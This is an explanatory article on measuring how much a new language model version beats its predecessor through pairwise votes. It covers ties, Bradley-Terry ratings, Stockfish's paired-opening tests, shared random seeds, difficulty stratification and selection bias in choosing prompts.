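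A ranking of several models can stay largely the same despite many ties if the models are far enough apart. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) took results for five text-generation models and replaced a growing share of them with random ties. Even when half the comparisons were ties, the Bradley-Terry ranking still had a 0.8 correlation with a ranking by average score. They add that this depends on how close the models are and how many comparisons there are, as the z-score formula would suggest.

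### How chess programmers deal with draws

Chess programs have an extreme form of the same problem. Stockfish, a free program that is stronger than any human player, has reached a draw rate "approaching 100%" against programs of similar strength when games start from balanced openings. A model of its results in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) puts the chance of a draw at 98.7% from a position Stockfish rates as even. The project's FAQ gives the example of a match in which one program wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. The z-score is 3.7, so that program is almost certainly stronger, but counting draws as half-wins gives it a lead of only 60 Elo points.

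The testers solved this by starting games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a clear advantage. Each version plays the same opening once from each side. A slightly stronger version might win from the better side and draw from the worse one, whereas the two versions would have drawn both games from a balanced opening. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, a guide to the project's testing system, calls unbalanced openings "definitely better" for testing.

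Fishtest scores the two games as a pair. If the opening is so lopsided that the side it favors wins both times, each version has one win and the pair counts as level. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that scoring in pairs saves a substantial number of games. In results for one small change, reported in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250426-1943* (2025), the new version won 102,068 games, lost 101,012 and drew 197,390, a gain of less than one Elo point. Treating the games as independent gives a z-score of 2.3, but scoring them in pairs gives 3.5. Without pairing, reaching 3.5 would take more than twice as many games. Similarly, a developer who collects several votes on each prompt should combine them into one score per prompt, because votes on the same two answers aren't independent.

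Stockfish's developers use a *sequential test*, which compares two hypotheses as the results come in, such as a gain of 0.5 points and a gain of 2.5, instead of fixing the number of games in advance. In the 2025 example, testing stopped once the results were about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. An ordinary sign test isn't safe for this purpose, because checking the z-score after every batch and stopping as soon as it exceeds 1.96 will produce false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

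The same change also had to pass a "non-regression" test, which uses a margin set in advance. The test checked whether the results fit a gain of 0.25 points better than a loss of 1.75. After 125,394 games, the new version had only 104 more wins than losses, which is no evidence of an improvement but was enough to favour the small gain over the loss. Because the margin protects only against a loss, this kind of test suits a developer who wants to simplify a model or make it cheaper to run without making its answers noticeably worse.

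The points in these hypotheses are *normalized Elo*, which accounts for how much individual results vary. Dividing the half-tie lead by the standard deviation of the scores does the same for the thousand-prompt example. The result is 0.60 if every prompt is contested, 0.33 if judges record ties on 70% of them, and 0.18 under forced choice. The length of a test is proportional to one over the square of this number, so the test must again be 3.3 times as long with the ties and 11 times as long under forced choice.

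Testers also use normalized Elo to choose between sets of openings. They have a program play about 60,000 games against itself, with a 30% difference in thinking time, and see which openings make the handicap easiest to detect. They avoid using an older version as the opponent because the newer one contains changes that did well on the current openings, which would bias the test in favor of those openings. A model developer could likewise choose prompts using two models whose difference is already known, neither of which is a version under test.

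Openings can also be too unbalanced. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user describes 1,000 games between two copies of Stockfish, one of which could search twice as many positions. The stronger copy won 416, lost 122 and drew 462. The user concluded that about a quarter of the openings were so lopsided that even this advantage could not decide the pair of games played from each. Such an opening is as uninformative as a perfectly balanced one, much like a prompt so hard that both versions fail it.

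Unbalanced openings make it easier to tell which version of a chess engine is stronger, but they also change the size of the Elo gap. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points on its predecessor and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. If we dropped the tied pairs, that ratio would correspond to a gap of 241 points. Both figures depend on the openings, just as a win rate depends on the prompts.

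## Can one rating per model describe two versions correctly?

A leaderboard gives each version one rating, fitted to votes against all its opponents. For the difference between two ratings to give the right win rate, three assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model have to hold:

- Each model has a single score, which applies to every prompt and every opponent.
- Log-odds add along a chain, so two leads of 60 Elo points make one of 120.
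- The prompts and judges stay much the same, so that votes from different months measure the same thing.

The Elo system makes the same assumptions, and its ratings also depend on the order of the votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) used 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches between 57 models to test how well each system preserves the order that voters gave. In groups of three models where the direct votes produced a consistent first, second and third, the Bradley-Terry ranking kept that order 77% of the time and the Elo ranking 68%. Some of the failures probably involve models that were nearly level or had few direct votes, so Bradley-Terry's 23% failure rate doesn't measure how often a single score is wrong.

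### Three versions whose ratings don't add up

Saturated prompts break the second assumption even when the contested prompts fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose a developer has three versions, A, B and C, from newest to oldest. As in the thousand-prompt example, 700 prompts are saturated, now for all three versions. On the other 300, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each version has a half-tie win rate of 59% against the one before it, which is a lead of 63 Elo points. Adding the two leads puts A 126 points ahead of C, which corresponds to a win rate of 67.4%.

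On the contested prompts, A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, so A beats C at 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time. On the whole set, A's win rate against C is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 94.1% = 63.2%.

That is a lead of 94 points instead of 126. The predicted 67.4% is above the 65% ceiling for such a set of prompts. The error grows with the number of releases between the two versions.

| Releases apart | Sum of the Elo gaps | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Actual Elo gap |
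|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 63 |
| 2 | 126 | 67.4% | 63.2% | 94 |
| 3 | 190 | 74.9% | 64.5% | 104 |
| 4 | 253 | 81.1% | 64.9% | 107 |

Collecting direct votes between A and C doesn't fix the ratings, because no set of three ratings can match the results for all three pairs. If each pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings put neighbouring versions 53 points apart. They predict win rates of 57.5% for neighbouring versions, which is too low, and 64.7% for A against C, which is too high.

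The example assumes that each release improves the answers to the same 300 prompts. If B instead improved on C on 300 coding prompts and A improved on B on 300 writing prompts, A would have an advantage over C on 600 prompts, and its win rate would be 68%. So if A has a 59% win rate against B, and B has a 59% win rate against C, A's win rate against C could be either 63% or 68%. To find out which, the developer has to compare A and C directly or use ratings that vary by prompt.

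Averaging win rates over prompts can also hide which version has the larger advantage. Suppose a new version is 100 Elo points ahead on 80% of prompts and 600 points behind on the other 20%. It wins 64% of the time on the first group and 3% on the second, or 52% overall, even though it is 40 points behind on average. Its win rate stays above 50% because losing almost every time on a prompt lowers the overall rate only a little more than losing three times in four.

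More prompts won't reveal the deficit if each gets only one vote. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that single votes on many prompts reveal the average chance of winning, but not the average gap behind it. They propose repeating the comparison of the same two models with the same user and task. The number of repeats needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest average gap that the ranking must detect. Arena's early data fell far short of this, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user on average.

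Aiyer and Shao treat the gap as a difference in usefulness, which assumes that judges become more consistent as that difference grows. If that is right, the average gap is the better guide for a developer who worries about rare but serious failures. The 52% still correctly measures how often judges prefer the new version.

### Near-copies get more one-sided votes

Bakshi and colleagues' study of 1.8 million Arena votes is the most direct test of ratings for version pairs. It starts from an objection to single scores that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. He pointed out that people who compare two recordings of the same piece of music will judge them on the few details that differ. The better recording may win quite consistently, even if the choice between either one and a completely different piece is a matter of taste. People might judge two versions of a language model in the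 same way.

The researchers labelled every pair of models by how closely related they were, without looking at the votes. They then added a multiplier, *k*, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = k × (s_i − s_j).

For unrelated models, k is 1. If k is above 1 for version pairs, votes between versions are more one-sided than the ratings predict. A multiplier of k = 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

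| Relationship | k without ties | 95% interval | k with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

The analysis without ties used 1.14 million votes on 2,650 model pairs, only 17 of which were version pairs. In one version pair, yi-large-preview won 65% of its decisive votes against yi-large, although the ratings implied 55%. In a typical size pair, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

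Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting a multiplier. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by votes against shared opponents. If one rating per model is enough, the two should rise together with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model.

Similar ratings alone don't explain the result, because unrelated models with rating gaps as small as those between related models had a slope of about 1. This comparison matters because related models tend to have similar ratings, and in the three-version example the best-fitting ratings underestimated the gap between neighbours.

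A smaller set of votes from 2025, covering 53 newer models, gave a multiplier of 1.24 for version pairs. The set was too small to rule out a multiplier of 1 for version pairs alone, but the three kinds of related pair together differed clearly from the Bradley-Terry prediction. Combining the two sets gives a multiplier of 1.35 for version pairs, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.62.

### More ties and more decisive votes

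Votes between versions have no winner more often than votes between unrelated models (44% against 35%). Dilution alone would therefore make results between versions closer to even. They can still be less even because near-copies give equally good answers to many prompts and differ consistently on the rest.

Suppose the ratings predict that a new version will win 60% of decisive votes. With a multiplier of 1.37, it wins 63.5%. If 44% of all votes have no winner, its half-tie win rate is 57.6%. An unrelated pair with the same rating gap and 35% ties would have a half-tie win rate of 56.5%. On decisive votes alone, the new version's lead over an even split is 13.5 points, compared with 10 for the unrelated pair. With half-ties, the leads are 7.6 and 6.5 points, so the new version's is about 1.17 times as large. The extra ties therefore offset more than half of the extra one-sidedness, which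 is roughly what happens in the real data when the multiplier falls from 1.37 to 1.19.

The multiplier for versions also depends on how "both are bad" votes are counted. In Davidson's model, it was 1.21 when every vote without a winner counted as a tie and 1.43 when only ordinary ties did. The multipliers for sizes and labs barely changed.

### Why the ratings go wrong

Judges may be comparing details, as in Debreu's example, but a mixture of prompts could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the prompts are coding and half are writing. An old version beats a rival at odds of 3 to 1 on coding and loses at 3 to 1 on writing, so the two models are level overall. A new version doubles the old one's odds against the rival on both kinds of prompt, so it wins at 6 to 1 on coding and loses at 3 to 2 on writing.

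| Comparison | Coding | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version against rival | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| New version against rival | 85.7% | 40.0% | 62.9% |
| New version against old version | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Votes against the rival put the new version 91 points ahead of the old one. Direct votes put it 120 points ahead, or 1.32 times as much, which is close to the multiplier Bakshi and colleagues found. Each version's results against the rival differ between coding and writing, and averaging them shrinks the measured gap. The two versions are strong and weak on the same prompts, so these differences cancel when the versions are compared directly. Two unrelated models have different strengths, so averaging would also shrink the gap measured by their direct votes.

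Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. If this were the whole explanation, the multiplier should have disappeared, but in the 2025 votes the multiplier for versions rose from 1.24 to 1.46. Adjusting for differences in the prompts each pair received also left the main result at 1.37. But topics are a crude way to sort prompts. Fixing one missing bracket and redesigning a large program both count as coding, and a saturated prompt can share a topic with a contested one.

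An experiment with language models as judges suggests that prompts play some part. Four judges picked the best of three answers, two from related models and one from an outsider. The researchers then replaced one of the related models' answers with an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength. If related models take votes mostly from each other, the outsider should do better against the remaining related model before the replacement than after it.

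With all 200 prompts pooled, the outsider's odds against the twin were about 10% higher when the near-copy was present. Within individual prompts, the odds were only about 3% higher, and the interval included zero. Across prompts, two versions' win shares had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

Differences between voters could have the same effect as differences between prompts. If some people like long answers and others dislike them, two long-winded versions will both do well with the first group and badly with the second. Arena's votes can't separate this effect from that of comparing details, because each prompt usually has one voter and one vote.

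In the 2025 votes, pairs of models whose answers were worded more similarly had more one-sided votes. After accounting for wording, knowing whether two models were related added almost nothing to predicting how one-sided their votes were, though it still helped in the 2024 votes. Similar wording may just reflect shared training data and methods, so it doesn't identify the cause either.

### Should anyone correct the ratings?

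The correction hardly changes the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes in the older log compare unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues added the multipliers, models moved by an average of 2.2 Elo points, none moved by more than 8, and no two related models swapped places.

The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. On held-out votes, ordinary ratings put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero. That figure covers all three kinds of related pair, and version pairs are a small part of it.

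Multiplying every gap between versions by 1.37 isn't a safe solution. The researchers tested whether multipliers learned from the older votes, and fixed in advance, would improve predictions for the 2025 models. They scored the predictions with *log loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual winner falls. The average penalty fell by 0.14 thousandths per vote, but the test was inconclusive because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 2.92 thousandths to a fall of 1.68 thousandths.

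The old multipliers seemed to overcorrect. When the researchers fitted ratings only to votes between unrelated models, the best single multiplier for all related pairs was about 1.1, both for the 2025 models and for new releases in the 2024 log. The possible improvement from such a small correction was too slight for the test to detect.

Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated a developer who can collect a fixed number of decisive votes on a new version, either against other models or against its predecessor. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the new version's estimated win rate over its predecessor.

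| Decisive votes | Against other models | Against the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Votes against other models leave a bias of about 2.5 points, however many the developer collects. About 260 direct votes between the two versions reduce the typical error to 3 points. Collecting them takes about 460 comparisons if 44% have no winner. The simulation assumes the multiplier of 1.37 is correct, so the bias would be smaller if the true figure is nearer 1.1. But direct votes were more accurate even at 100 votes, where chance causes most of the error.

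### When luck decides a vote

Direct votes still depend on which answers the two versions happen to write. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, and can win a vote against an identical copy of itself.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) removes some of this luck by giving both models the same random numbers. If the two models assign the same probabilities to the next word, they then choose the same word. This requires only running both models with the same random seed.

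The paper's example is a prompt with one good answer and one bad one. The new version gives the good answer 60% of the time and the old version 50%. If the versions use separate random numbers, the new version wins when it gives the good answer and the old one doesn't, which happens in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of comparisons. The old version wins 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If they share random numbers and use a suitable sampling method, any draw that leads the old version to the good answer also leads the new one there, so the new version wins 10% of comparisons and never loses.

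| Random numbers | New version wins | Ties | Old version wins | Half-tie win rate | Decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 30% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| Shared | 10% | 90% | 0% | 55% | 100% |

The half-tie win rate is the same in both rows because sharing the random numbers removes equal numbers of lucky wins and lucky losses. The decisive win rate rises from 60% to 100%, so it depends on the sampling method as well as the models. A user who asks once still has a 40% chance of a bad answer from the new version, so the 100% doesn't mean that every user gets a better answer.

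With more than two models, the ranking can also depend on whether the models share random numbers during sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. The models give the good answer to one prompt 40%, 48% and 50% of the time, and to the other 100%, 90% and 89% of the time. If only wins count, the third model ranks first with separate random numbers and the first model ranks first with shared ones. Counting each tie as half a win would rank the first model first in both cases, so this reversal also depends on the tie rule.

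In the experiment with real answers, GPT-4o compared six Llama models' answers to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, with ten random seeds. Three of the models were compressed copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For the least compressed copy, sharing random numbers raised the number of ties by 24% against the original and by 11% and 15% against the other two copies. With separate random numbers, the original and this copy shared first place, with average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared ones, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first.

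Some of the decisive votes in an ordinary comparison of similar versions therefore result from luck in sampling. These votes push the decisive win rate towards 50% and make a real difference harder to detect. In the example with one good and one bad answer, models that share random numbers need only a fifth as many comparisons to reach the same certainty under the z-score formula. On tests with correct answers, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples for similar models. Sharing random numbers works best for near-copies that divide text into the same tokens, as many versions of one model do. A developer can do this internally, but visitors to an arena can't control how the models sample.

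### Rankings made mostly of ties

If ties aren't broken at random, a Bradley-Terry fit may have very few decisive votes to use. Levtsov and Ustalov studied this using nine programs that label comments as toxic or harmless. When they rounded each program's output to yes or no, 88% of the comparisons became ties. They counted each tie as half a win for each side.

Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that Bradley-Terry does poorly with so many ties, because the programs' scores become hard to tell apart. The best and worst programs were only about 55 Elo points apart, although their accuracies were 89.5% and 75.4%. The ranking was much more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, and its correlation with the ranking by accuracy was 0.93. But such a ranking is fragile when the number of comparisons is fixed. They sampled a few hundred comparisons for each pair, and with 88% ties, only a few dozen had a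 winner.

A second test used eight programs that sort reviews into five levels of sentiment. About two thirds of the comparisons were ties, and the ranking stayed the same across different random samples. But the ranking's correlation with accuracy was 0.69, lower than in the test with more ties, so the share of ties evidently isn't all that affects the quality of a ranking. Both tests used simple classifiers, and a chatbot comparison with many ties may behave differently.

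### When the prompts change

The assumption of stable conditions fails when two versions collect their votes at different times. Suppose the old version met a rival when 30% of prompts were saturated, and an equally good new version met the same rival when 70% were. If the old version's win rate was 71% and the new version's was 59%, as in the earlier example of steady progress, the new version would be rated more than 90 points lower.

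Ratings would adjust to new prompts if every model stayed in battles, but arenas retire old models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 205 of Chatbot Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. It also uses a simulation with four models and two kinds of task to show how this can affect ratings. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Most battles used the first task early on, then shifted to the second.

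When D retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted, and B never faced D on the task where D was stronger. B and C ranked higher than they did when all four models kept playing, and A and D ranked lower. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates for the simulation, so the result shows that retirement can change a ranking, but not how often it does on the real site.

In the older Arena log, changing conditions don't seem to explain the results for version pairs. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a new score each week, based only on that week's votes, the multiplier for versions was 1.36, almost the same as before.

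A more recent change affected both the prompts and the treatment of ties. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site had been turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models since March. On May 12, it began counting votes from these battles in the rankings, and it planned to add the votes from March to May gradually. These battles start mid-conversation and have longer requests, harder prompts, and more coding and instruction-following than the site's usual battles. Arena discards a vote if the user skips it, so every vote that counts has a winner.

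Harder prompts should be saturated less often, and discarding skips removes many of the saturated prompts that remain. In the thousand-prompt example, the new version's half-tie win rate is 59% under Arena's usual rule. If users skipped every saturated prompt in the new kind of battle, the new version would win 80% of the votes there. If those votes made up a quarter of the total, its overall win rate would rise to about 64% and its lead would grow from 63 to 102 Elo points, even though neither version had changed.

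In these votes, users favour the answer on the left, and they favour models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as it does for length and formatting. These terms don't adjust for the harder prompts or the missing ties. The ratings of two versions on the same leaderboard can therefore be based on different kinds of votes, particularly if the older version left the site before March 2026.

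## Does separating prompts by difficulty recover the difference?

If the mix of prompts can change a win rate, one remedy is to report results for easy and hard prompts separately. Statisticians call this *stratification*, and it has three steps:

1. Label the difficulty of every prompt before seeing the votes. Each group of similarly difficult prompts is a *difficulty stratum*.
2. Count the wins, ties and losses in each stratum.
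3. Choose the mix of prompts that the overall result should describe, and weight the strata to match it.

Suppose a public arena and an engineering firm compare the same two model versions. They get identical results at each difficulty level, but the firm's prompts are much harder overall.

| Stratum | Wins–ties–losses per 100 | Half-tie win rate | Share of arena's prompts | Share of firm's prompts |
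|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5–91–4 | 50.5% | 70% | 10% |
| Moderate | 30–55–15 | 57.5% | 20% | 30% |
| Hard | 60–20–20 | 70.0% | 10% | 60% |

The arena's overall win rate for the new version is

0.7 × 50.5% + 0.2 × 57.5% + 0.1 × 70% = 53.9%,

and the firm's is

0.1 × 50.5% + 0.3 × 57.5% + 0.6 × 70% = 64.3%.

These are leads of 27 and 102 Elo points. They differ only because the two evaluators used different mixes of easy and hard prompts, but a reader who saw only the totals would think the evaluators disagreed about the new version. If the evaluators publish the results for each difficulty level, a reader can work out the total for any other mix.

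The decisive win rates are closer together, at 67% for the arena and 73% for the firm. To calculate them, the analyst has to weight the wins and losses before dividing. Averaging the three strata's decisive rates instead would give the arena 60%, because the easy stratum would get 70% of the weight although it supplies only 27% of the decisive votes.

Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of hard prompts. If the firm ran 1,000 prompts in its own mix, its 64.3% result would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If it instead reweighted 1,000 arena votes, the margin would be about 4.9 points, because only 100 hard prompts would carry 60% of the weight.

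LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* (November 2025) reweights real votes by occupation rather than difficulty. About 28% of Arena's prompts concern software and 25% concern writing. LMArena recalculated its ratings so that eight occupational fields counted equally. It left out the smaller fields because giving them more weight would have made the results too noisy. With equal weighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points and the thinking variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth with 1439. On the most expert prompts, the same Claude model came first with 1501 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth with 1465.

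Reweighting also assumes that prompts in the same stratum are interchangeable. If the arena's hard prompts are mostly about mathematics and the firm's are mostly about old software, a 70% win rate on one set is weak evidence of the win rate on the other. The firm could check by running a small sample of its own hard prompts.

### Asking a model which prompts are hard

The quickest way to label prompts by difficulty is to have a language model rate them. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to score prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They then compared people's votes on 50 prompts that scored above 8 and 50 that scored below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 52% of the high-scoring prompts and 22% of the low-scoring ones.

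Each group has only 50 prompts, but the difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. However, 22% is a share of all comparisons, and GPT-4 could have won so few because most of the others were ties. The two percentages show that GPT-4 won more often on the high-scoring prompts, but not whether it also lost more often.

A year later, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, described the selection process behind Arena-Hard-Auto. They started with 200,000 Arena prompts, removed duplicates, long conversations and prompts in other languages than English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities:

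- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They drew two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics to make the 500-prompt test.

One experiment tested whether the scores were meaningful by comparing three pairs of models, including two sizes of Claude 3, on 50 prompts at each score from 0 to 7. In all three pairs, the stronger model's advantage became clearer as the score rose. GPT-4 Turbo both scored the prompts and judged the answers, so the selection might have favoured prompts that suit that judge. When Llama 3 70B chose the prompts instead, the resulting test was about as good.

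Li and colleagues measure a test's *separability* as the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 leading models, separability was 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto, 83.2% for the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0 and 22.6% for MT-Bench. Arena-Hard-Auto has three times as many prompts as MT-Bench, which must explain some of its advantage. A fairer comparison used two sets of 250 prompts, one selected and one random, from another collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The selected set separated 86.7% of pairs and the random set 75.6%. The gap was wider for agreement with Arena's human ranking, where the selected set scored 88.6% and the random set 36.4%.

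Arena soon applied the same criteria to the prompts behind its human votes. For *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) had Llama 3 70B label more than a million prompts, about 20% of which met at least six criteria. Llama 3 8B, a small model, performed about as well as the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 across all English prompts but ranked much lower on the hard ones. People cast these votes, so bias in an automatic judge can't explain the drop.

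Imperfect difficulty labels can still recover most of the difference. In the thousand-prompt example, suppose a model labels 240 of the 300 contested prompts as hard, along with 70 of the 700 saturated ones. The new version's half-tie win rate is then 73% in the hard stratum and 53% in the easy one. The hard stratum therefore recovers 23 of the 30 points by which the new version's win rate on contested prompts exceeds 50%. The labels recover just as much under forced choice, where there are no ties to drop.

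A bigger problem is that difficult prompts don't always separate two models. One example in the Hard Prompts announcement asks for a step-by-step solution of the integral of e^(−x²). It meets six of the seven criteria, but two recent models will both get it right because the result is in standard textbooks. Another example asks for ten sentences that end with the word "apple". It meets only three criteria, yet a model can easily get one of the ten wrong. The criteria describe what a person would have to know, and may miss what is difficult for a model.

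Hard strata can also differ in subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical prompts, and LMArena reports that software makes up a much larger share of hard prompts than of expert ones. A version that improved only at coding could therefore seem to have improved at difficult work in general. Labelling prompts by subject as well as difficulty would reveal this.

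### Measuring difficulty from other models' results

If the prompts have correct answers, an analyst can measure their difficulty. The simplest measure is the share of other models that pass each prompt. A prompt that nineteen out of twenty models pass is probably saturated. One that ten pass is more likely to separate two versions, and one that none pass may be too hard to separate any. The set of models should exclude both versions under test and, preferably, their close relatives, which tend to fail on the same prompts.

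*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, uses the same data more carefully. A common form gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When *a* is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the prompt as the opponent. The model passes half the time if its ability equals the prompt's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If it is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, which may mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. A pass rate alone can't distinguish such a prompt from a properly difficult one.

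The formula also gives the statistical information a prompt provides about a model's ability, a² × P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model passes half the time. For the same a, it takes about five prompts with a 95% pass rate to provide as much information as one with a 50% pass rate.

All of this requires many models to answer the same prompts, which rarely happens in an arena. Among the 128,287 comparisons in the public votes behind Frick and colleagues' Prompt-to-Leaderboard, different pairs of models almost never answer the same prompt.

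### Predicting a rating for each prompt

Very narrow strata receive too few votes. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable SQL leaderboard needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, which would require collecting about a million votes in total. A developer comparing only two versions has an easier task, because they can write the SQL prompts themselves and have a judge compare the answers.

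Prompt-to-Leaderboard tries to overcome the shortage by learning from similar prompts. It uses a small language model whose final layer outputs a Bradley-Terry score for each chatbot instead of predicting the next word. It can therefore compare any two chatbots on a prompt nobody has voted on.

The method builds a leaderboard for a company's own mix of requests by predicting the win rates on each request, averaging them and fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to the averages. Averaging win rates before fitting the scores avoids the distortion that comes from averaging Elo gaps. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to get close to the ranking that thousands of votes produced.

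In January 2025, Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on Chatbot Arena with a system that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models it predicted would do best. The best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. A 25-point lead is a win rate of only about 54%, but the system could not have achieved it unless different models were better at different prompts.

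The method can also be used to look for regressions, requests on which a new model does worse. It predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do substantially better than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on arithmetic and substantially worse on suspenseful horror stories. A single rating would not have shown these differences because it averages over both kinds of request.

The main limitation for comparing two versions is that a new release has no score until people have voted on it. Even then, the estimate for a rare kind of request comes mostly from votes on other kinds, so the predictions may miss the loss of a narrow skill, such as writing in an uncommon programming language. They are better used to choose which requests to test directly than to replace direct testing.

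Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, reduce the number of votes in another way, by favouring the pairs of models they are least certain about, given the prompt and earlier votes. In simulations and on three sets of real comparisons, this found the best model for each prompt with fewer votes than random pairing. The aim was to choose a model, so a developer who wants to know the size of an improvement would still need to correct for the uneven sampling.

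### When the results choose the prompts

Ignoring the labels and keeping only the prompts on which the versions turned out to differ is circular, because chance then affects both the votes and which of them are counted.

Suppose the new version has a 60% chance of winning each vote, on every prompt, and three judges vote on each of 1,000 prompts. The developer keeps only the prompts with a unanimous verdict, reasoning that these show the clearest differences. The new version wins all three votes on 0.6³, or 21.6%, of prompts and loses all three on 0.4³, or 6.4%. On the 280 prompts that remain, its win rate is

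216 / 280 = 77%.

The lead has risen from 70 Elo points to 211, three times its true size, although the prompts were all exactly alike. If the developer collected new votes on the same 280 prompts, the win rate would fall back to about 60%.

Unanimous verdicts treat both versions equally, so they exaggerate a lead but don't create one. Testing a new version on the old one's failures is worse because it can create a lead. Suppose two identical versions each have a 70% chance of passing any prompt. The old version runs 1,000 prompts and fails 300. The developer turns these into a "hard" test, and the new version passes 210 of them. The pass rate appears to rise from 0% to 70%, and the half-tie win rate is 85%. If the old version tried the 300 prompts again, it would also pass about 210.

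Prompts that the old version failed are still worth keeping because they show developers whether known problems have been fixed. A fair comparison runs both versions again on those prompts and ignores the run used to select them. Even then, the old version's weak spots will be overrepresented, and the new version's may not appear. A test that collects failures from several unrelated models has less of this problem.

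Difficulty labels can also become circular. If a developer tries five ways of labelling difficulty and publishes the one with the largest gap, the same votes are used to choose the strata and to measure the gap. The same problem arises if a developer uses Prompt-to-Leaderboard to find prompts that favour a new version, then reports that version's win rate on the votes that trained the predictor. In both cases, a fresh set of votes would give an estimate without this selection bias.

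### What does Arena Expert show?

LMArena introduced its Expert category in November 2025 to be more selective than its Hard category. DeepSeek V3 classifies each prompt by whether it reflects an expert's reasoning, without using the answers or votes. Only 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for Hard.

Ratings are more spread out on expert prompts. Small sets of votes tend to spread ratings by chance, so LMArena randomly sampled the other categories to match the number of expert votes. With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models' ratings spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts.

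Dilution could explain this. If no expert prompts were saturated, and saturation were the only difference between the categories, about a third of all prompts would have to be saturated to shrink 84 points to 56. But that is an average for 30 models, and some pairs differ greatly from it. In LMArena's December 2025 ratings, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly level on general prompts (1460 and 1465) but 105 points apart on expert ones (1545 and 1440).

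If a third of general prompts were saturated and the rest resembled the expert ones, Opus 4.5 would lead by about 70 points on them, but it was 5 points behind. Even if every prompt outside the Expert category were saturated, the 5.5% of prompts in that category would still put Opus 4.5 about 6 points ahead.

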